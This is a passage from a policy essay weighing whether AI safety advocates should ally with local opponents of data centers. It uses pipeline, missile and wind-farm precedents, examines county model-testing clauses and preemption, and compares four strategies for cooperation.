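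Supporters of carbon storage see carbon pipelines like Summit's as a way to fight climate change. But several environmental groups also opposed Summit, because they doubt that carbon storage works or think it prolongs the use of fossil fuels, so they and the farmers could remain allies. The farmers brought a commitment to property rights from one fight to the next, but there is little evidence that many of them adopted the climate movement's program. Trump won Nebraska by about 20 points in 2024.

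### Wind and solar farms

The national climate movement usually supports the wind and solar projects that neighbors oppose. The neighbors object to lost farmland, spoiled views, turbine noise and the effect on house prices. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) mapped 649 disputes over energy projects around the world and found that low-carbon projects provoked about as much conflict as fossil fuel ones. More than a quarter of the projects that met resistance had been canceled, suspended or delayed. The rate for all projects is presumably lower, because the study covered only disputes prominent enough for researchers to record.

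Most of this opposition has remained local in its aims, even where opponents have copied tactics from elsewhere. By the end of 2024, Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law had counted 459 American counties and municipalities with severe restrictions on wind or solar power. Counties that adopt these restrictions have usually stopped at regulating their own land. Cass County, Nebraska, for example, refused a solar farm and later paused data centers.

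Rural opponents of wind and solar projects who joined a wider movement often joined a campaign against renewable energy. Susan Ralston, who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, fought a solar project near her home in Virginia and founded Citizens for Responsible Solar, which then advised local groups in other states. In 2021 Ohio gave county commissioners the power to ban large wind and solar farms from unincorporated land, but no similar power over gas plants. In January 2025 President Trump paused federal approvals for wind projects across the country. Opponents of a single wind farm had many potential national allies who also wanted to stop it.

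Ontario provides the clearest evidence that siting disputes can damage a wider cause. In 2009 the province's Liberal government took away most of municipalities' power over wind farms. Leah Stokes estimated in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016) that the party lost 4 to 10 percentage points in precincts near turbines. A Conservative government elected in 2018 canceled hundreds of renewable energy contracts and repealed the 2009 law. Many other issues decided that election, but anger among people living near turbines had already given the Conservatives an issue in rural districts.

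### When the ties held

The alliances that lasted had an objection that moving the project would not resolve. Rerouting Keystone XL satisfied the people who worried about the Sandhills, but not those who objected to eminent domain. The lasting alliances also had other projects to oppose. Gulf and West Coast campaigners faced a cluster of similar terminals, and Nebraska's landowners soon had a second pipeline company to resist, whereas the MX alliance had no comparable project to keep it together.

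Someone the locals trusted usually connected them to the wider movement. McAdam suspects that the messenger's standing matters even more than the message, though he concedes that there is almost no research on the question. The Mormon leaders fit his suggestion well, but Kleeb fits it less well because she was a Democrat in a Republican state and had to earn her standing.

Above all, the same decision could satisfy both local opponents and the wider movement. When a president refused Keystone's permit, ranchers kept their land and climate campaigners stopped the pipeline. With wind farms, the two groups wanted opposite decisions, and skilled organizing could not have changed that. These patterns come from only a handful of cases. The MX and Keystone alliances are also famous partly because they won, and McAdam objects to this kind of selection.

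Data centers meet some of these conditions. Electricity bills in the PJM region stay higher even if a project moves to the next county. Developers have plans for more than 1,500 sites, so there will nearly always be another fight. Amy Kremer of Humans First has the conservative credentials to be a plausible broker. But no single official can give both local opponents and AI safety advocates what they want. A county that refuses a rezoning protects its farmland while leaving the company free to train the same model elsewhere without a safety test. The comparison with Keystone fails here because climate campaigners saw the pipeline as part of the harm, so stopping it was a victory for them too. The MX missile is a closer precedent for AI safety advocates. The desert's residents objected to the missiles' location, while the disarmament movement objected to the missiles themselves, and most of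 the residents' reasons to stay involved ended when the missiles went to Wyoming.

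## Should AI safety advocates ally with data center opponents?

AI safety advocates have good reason to work with data center opponents against secrecy and for accountability, but not to join every campaign against a data center, since a campaign can succeed by sending the project elsewhere. Supporters of an alliance reply that the opponents are numerous and have some power over the companies, while AI safety advocates are few and have little power over them.

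### Can a building site give the public bargaining power?

The organizer Astra Taylor and her coauthor Saul Levin argued in the Guardian that local opposition to data centers can give people leverage over AI. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor said people need that leverage to have any democratic control over the technology. Ordinary citizens don't have a direct line to the president or millions of dollars to spend on politics, she argued, but they can disrupt construction. She calls data centers "local chokepoints", where people can meet and push back against the companies.

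Taylor was answering Holly Buck, a professor at the University at Buffalo, who called a moratorium "a massive strategic blunder for the Left" in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. Buck expects moratoria to push environmental harm onto places with weaker governments and to concentrate wealth further. The second effect is plausible, because companies that already own data centers would face less competition if nobody could build new ones. Buck would instead regulate AI as a public utility, roughly as states regulate power companies. Taylor likes the idea of democratic governance but doubts the public can get it without first threatening something the industry needs. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), an opposing article in Jacobin, also treats a moratorium as leverage rather than the final goal.

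Taylor is right that leverage matters, but the argument is weakest at county hearings, where opponents have done best. Bargaining also requires that opponents be willing to let a data center go ahead in return for the rule they want, and that the other side be able to grant that rule. Neither condition holds in a county, where few residents would trade their farmland for a safety test and no developer can offer the county commission a federal law. A state comes closer because its legislature can both pause construction and regulate models. Congress could make the whole trade, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill attempts to do.

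Advocates might benefit from the threat of a moratorium even if they don't support one. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the pro-safeguards group Public First Action, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by relying on very limited regulation, because "plan B is Bernie at the moment". A company that fears a national construction ban may accept safety tests as a milder alternative.

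A movement's radicals can help its moderates, but they can also hurt them if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. In April 2026, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and a man who had written about AI's risk to humanity threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. If AI safety advocates and data center opponents were allied, either attack could discredit both groups.

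A different objection is that local opposition puts little pressure on the companies. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) point out that campaigns do best against speculative projects that might never have gone ahead, while well-funded developers usually get to build. They suspect that AI companies may be counting on the fight as a distraction, since the companies can tolerate losing some proposals and would rather argue about buildings than about how their products should be used in medicine or law.

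Schneier and Sanders still applaud the opposition as a starting point for taxes on AI computing and limits on corporate money in politics. But they think the AI companies' arguments about safety are more marketing than principle, and that election campaigns should not become debates about superintelligence. People can agree with an AI safety advocate about a data center but think the advocate's main concern is hype.

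### People who have just begun to organize

The best argument for allying with data center opponents is how many people they turn out. Stop the AI Race, the largest AI safety protest in US history, drew 200 people to San Francisco in March 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Earlier protests had drawn about 25. Planning commission meetings in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, normally draw an audience of about three. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to one, and more than 100 of them spoke against a data center. The meeting went on past 2 a.m.

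Many local data center opponents had presumably never organized anything before. They now know each other and have learned how to pressure officials, and some will not have made up their minds about AI. If AI safety advocates never talk to them, they will hear about AI only from other campaigners and the companies.

Advocates may have little time to form an alliance. Howell Township adopted a six-month moratorium that November, the developer withdrew, and the residents no longer had a project to fight. Advocates therefore have to arrive while a project is pending, when residents have the least time for another subject. They would be more welcome if they offered useful help, such as with a public-records request or reading a contract.

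Joint campaigns have been awkward so far. In February 2026, Pause AI held a protest in Britain with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended because he thinks AI could destroy humanity, found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and felt he was supporting a general protest against big technology companies. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, told Understanding AI that Senator Sanders's warnings about human survival had alienated some people on the labor left.

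Advocates would also have little influence inside a broad coalition. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes safety as "a very junior partner" in the movement against AI. It cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who expects environmental and labor groups to win whenever the coalition has to make trade-offs, because they have more members and lobbyists. When Ocasio-Cortez helped announce the moratorium bill, she used the word "existential" for problems like deepfakes and electricity costs, not for human extinction. Yet Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, thinks populism may be the only way to get safety concerns heard. A reader replied that advocates should earn trust by making trades with the populist left.

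That advice would need to change for conservative communities. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a national alliance with local strength. One member and its partners helped pass at least 17 local moratoria in North Carolina, and another worked with communities in Indiana to stop at least a dozen projects. But a farmer who fought both a solar farm and a data center may not want to join a coalition of environmental groups. AI safety advocates who become full members could gain allies in some counties but lose them in others.

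### Would a moratorium satisfy voters?

Masley worries that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants heavy regulation of the AI industry to prevent catastrophes. A politician could then back a data center moratorium, take credit for acting on AI and move on. If someone later proposed rules for frontier models, many voters might think they no longer needed another AI law.

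Neither Florida nor New York shows whether restricting data centers weakens the demand for AI laws. In Florida, DeSantis's data center bill passed and his AI bill died, but the House speaker's stated objections to the AI bill had nothing to do with the data center law. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier model safety, in December 2025, seven months before she ordered the pause on data center permits.

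Masley concedes that voters might get rules on both data centers and AI models. His argument also assumes that public attention would otherwise go to frontier models, but it might go to other issues, such as gasoline prices. State legislative sessions in 2027 will provide a better test. If he is right, states that pause data center construction should be less likely to pass laws regulating AI models than politically similar states that don't. Until then, advocates can limit the risk by endorsing only candidates who commit to both kinds of rule, and by saying openly that a construction moratorium doesn't require AI models to be tested.

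### Water claims and the belief that AI is useless

Masley also worries that the backlash leads people to underestimate AI. Someone who believes that each chatbot prompt wastes a shocking amount of water will find it hard to believe that the same prompt does something powerful. Such people often refuse to try the tools, so they don't see how quickly the models are improving. Masley considers that improvement the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously.

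This is probably true of some people, but those who avoid AI still worry about it. Annenberg found more fear of harm among non-users than among heavy users. Non-users may expect the wrong harm, though. Someone who thinks AI is useless might still support testing it, as they would a toy, but see no urgency in testing whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon.

The argument about credibility is stronger. AI safety advocates ask people to accept that machines could become more capable than humans and escape human control. Listeners can't easily check that, so they will judge the advocates partly by their honesty about claims that are easy to check. If an advocate repeats the false claim that data centers are using up the nation's water, a legislator who knows better has a reason to dismiss the advocate's other claims. Masley adds that bad statistics attract supporters who don't mind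 them, and such supporters would be a poor base for a movement that depends on careful judgment.

Critics already make this kind of attack. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, Omaar accused the bill's sponsors of starting with the moratorium and then casting "a net of disparate fears wide enough to build support for it". Omaar works for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, and would have criticized the bill in any case. But the criticism is easy to make when the alliance's members plainly disagree about what the danger is.

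Masley knows of no AI safety group that promotes the false water claims, but he warns that people in an alliance might be tempted to. Advocates can avoid this problem by choosing well-founded complaints, such as secrecy. They can argue without exaggeration that a county should know who is building a data center before it votes.

Sharing a platform with people who make weak claims is harder. An advocate who speaks at a rally under a banner about stolen water will be asked about that claim. Correcting allies in private is usually kinder and more effective than correcting them in public, and it can help them win. In Howell Township, for example, almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. A developer could have answered most of them just by promising a closed-loop cooling system, without conceding anything on noise, taxes or secrecy.

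However, advocates who show up only to correct people's figures will win few allies. Masley believes that most communities would accept data centers if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits. He may be right, but a resident who has just learned that her commissioners signed an NDA is unlikely to accept that argument from a stranger. He does want advocates to reach out to opponents and treat them as intelligent friends who are wrong about one question.

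### Would AI safety become a Democratic cause?

Soon after Sanders announced his moratorium in March 2026, some people in AI safety worried that it would tie their cause to left-wing environmentalism and make later model rules harder to pass. Similarly, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge wrote in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that a progressive-led moratorium could make safety a "left" issue just when it needs support from both parties. But Purser thought the bill might instead push Republicans to think harder about AI. A reader defended the bill as coalition building, since people worried about jobs or the environment might listen to a warning about AI from someone who took their concerns seriously.

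An AI safety law that Trump opposed would need Republican support. Democrats will control Congress from January, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With the 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats they had by November 6, Democrats would need the votes of 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

Opposition to data centers is less partisan than the Sanders bill. Brookings reports that Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has supported a moratorium in her own state. Senator Hawley did not endorse the Sanders proposal, but he said it was getting at "the real concern people have". AI safety therefore risks becoming a one-party cause mainly if advocates tie it to a single progressive bill. Working with Republican county commissioners would, if anything, reduce that risk.

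AI safety advocates and data center opponents could still split over federal legislation. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Many safety advocates might accept that trade, since the power to block models is close to what they most want. Some data center opponents would fight it. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues that regulating AI "goes hand in hand" with regulating data centers and that states must stay free to do it. Safety advocates in a full alliance would have to choose between supporting the bill and keeping their partners.

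### What could a county clause on model testing do?

Some advocates have proposed bringing AI safety directly into the local fights by persuading officials to add a clause about untested models to a data center ban, or campaigners to add one to a ballot measure. The clause would be meant to make people ask what an untested model is, which it could do even if a court struck it down.

Suppose a county's data center ordinance lets a company train or run a frontier model in the county only after an independent laboratory has tested the model for dangerous capabilities and the company has filed the results with the county clerk. The county would have to answer four legal and practical questions.

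A county can often attach conditions to a data center's permit, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo 2026), but courts generally expect those conditions to address the effects of using the land, such as noise at the property line. A model that helps a stranger in another state write malicious software is not such an effect, at least in the ordinary sense, so the company would argue that a condition meant to prevent this regulates software. The county's position would be weakest in a Dillon's Rule state, where it would need a state law authorizing the condition.

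Some counties have little authority over data centers. Most Texas counties have no general zoning power, according to Compute Law Blog. Hood County is the exception, but its officials rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene, Resilience reported. West Virginia's counties have no say over certified "high impact" projects.

State law can override local AI rules. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, cancels any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. The testing clause is such a rule, so it would have no effect in California. Monterey Park's ban on data centers is much safer because it regulates land use. Other states may follow California's approach. An Illinois bill would deny even home-rule cities the power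 to regulate how companies process personal data, according to LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*.

**Could federal law block the county's clause?** Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine the Supreme Court derives from the Constitution, states and localities may not unduly burden trade between states. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect challenges to state data center laws on this ground. The county's clause could face one too, because a model trained there can have customers in all 50 states. The challenge might fail, since the county's clause would apply equally to local and out-of-state companies, but the county would have to pay to defend it in court. Congress could also block the clause. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal to stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development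 of AI models" for three years. Counties get their powers from the states, so the proposal would probably block the county's clause too.

**Could the county enforce the clause?** Benton County, Arkansas, fines violators of its data center ordinance $1,000, which AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* cites as a weak penalty. Even if charged daily, the fine would total $365,000 a year, less than 0.004% of the price of a $10 billion campus. The power to revoke a permit would be a serious threat, but the county has no one qualified to judge a test of a frontier model. A company could also train the model elsewhere and use the local site for something the clause does not cover.

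The clause would most likely produce a lawsuit, some news coverage and no tests. Advocates who want publicity may consider that a good result, but the county would have to pay for lawyers and might end up settling, as Saline Township did. If a judge struck down the whole ordinance, residents could lose protections they cared about because of one they never asked for. Anyone who proposes such a clause should first tell the commissioners about these risks, and should at least write it so that the rest of the ordinance survives if the clause is struck down.

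A statewide ballot measure would be easier to defend in court than a county one, because states have much broader powers. But many states limit each initiative to a single subject, and a court might decide that a construction ban and a testing rule are separate subjects.

A contract is probably the most practical way to combine the two causes. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings, this requirement covers perhaps five to eight companies. A county negotiating a community benefits agreement could ask the data center's developer to name the company that will use the site, and to require in the lease that the company follow its published plan for any model it trains there. The company would have trouble explaining a refusal because it already claims to follow the plan. The county would gain a right to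 complain if the company broke its promise, though it would still need outside experts to detect the breach.

### Four ways to respond

The table compares the main options for AI safety advocates.

| Option | What advocates would do | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full alliance | Join campaigns for moratoria and help to fight individual sites | Numbers and trust | Association with allies' weak claims and other priorities |
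| Cooperation on shared demands | Campaign together for disclosure and accountability | Useful rules even if nobody changes their mind about AI | Less help with what residents want most |
| Outreach only | Attend meetings and explain the risks of advanced AI | Low cost and few commitments | Busy residents have little reason to listen |
| Staying apart | Concentrate on legislators and experts | Independence | Others shape what new activists think about AI |

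In a full alliance, advocates would spend most of their effort on blocking buildings, and blocking them one county at a time would hardly delay AI. Staying away would protect advocates' reputation, but they would miss the rare occasions when hundreds of people in a small town want to talk about an AI company. Outreach without helping to block the data center is better than staying away, though residents may wonder why someone who wants their attention won't help with their problem.

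The two groups can avoid most of these difficulties by cooperating on demands that are useful to both. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill contains a good model that does not depend on a moratorium. The U.S. Senate text would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on AI data centers, covering their water and energy use, noise, emissions, jobs, and agreements over land and utilities. The Secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information. The reports would not cover what the servers are used for, but Congress could add each site's computing capacity and whether anyone trains frontier models there. Residents could then use the same report to learn about a nearby data center that safety regulators use to decide which sites to examine.

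Companies would object that publishing the location of training sites helps spies and saboteurs. Regulators could keep the locations confidential, as they do with other sensitive information, and still publish the water and noise figures.

Both groups could also demand whistleblower protection. Purser recommends it for workers who notice dangers to public health or national security. A broad enough law would protect both an engineer who reports a dangerous model and a technician who reports turbines running without a permit.

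None of this would stop a data center, and advocates should admit that to the residents they work with. Some residents will decide they have no use for such help. A fuller alliance would make more sense in a state that paused construction until it passed a law on model testing, because residents and advocates would then both want the legislature to keep that condition. None of the moratoria the new governors have promised is known to include such a condition.

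Advocates could test the cooperative approach on a small scale before committing to it. They could offer the disclosure terms to ten counties with pending projects, help residents campaign for them, and return six months later to ask the local organizers to endorse a state law on model testing. If most organizers agreed, the approach would be worth extending to a hundred counties. If they all refused, the advocates would have lost only a few evenings at township meetings, and some counties might know more about nearby data centers.
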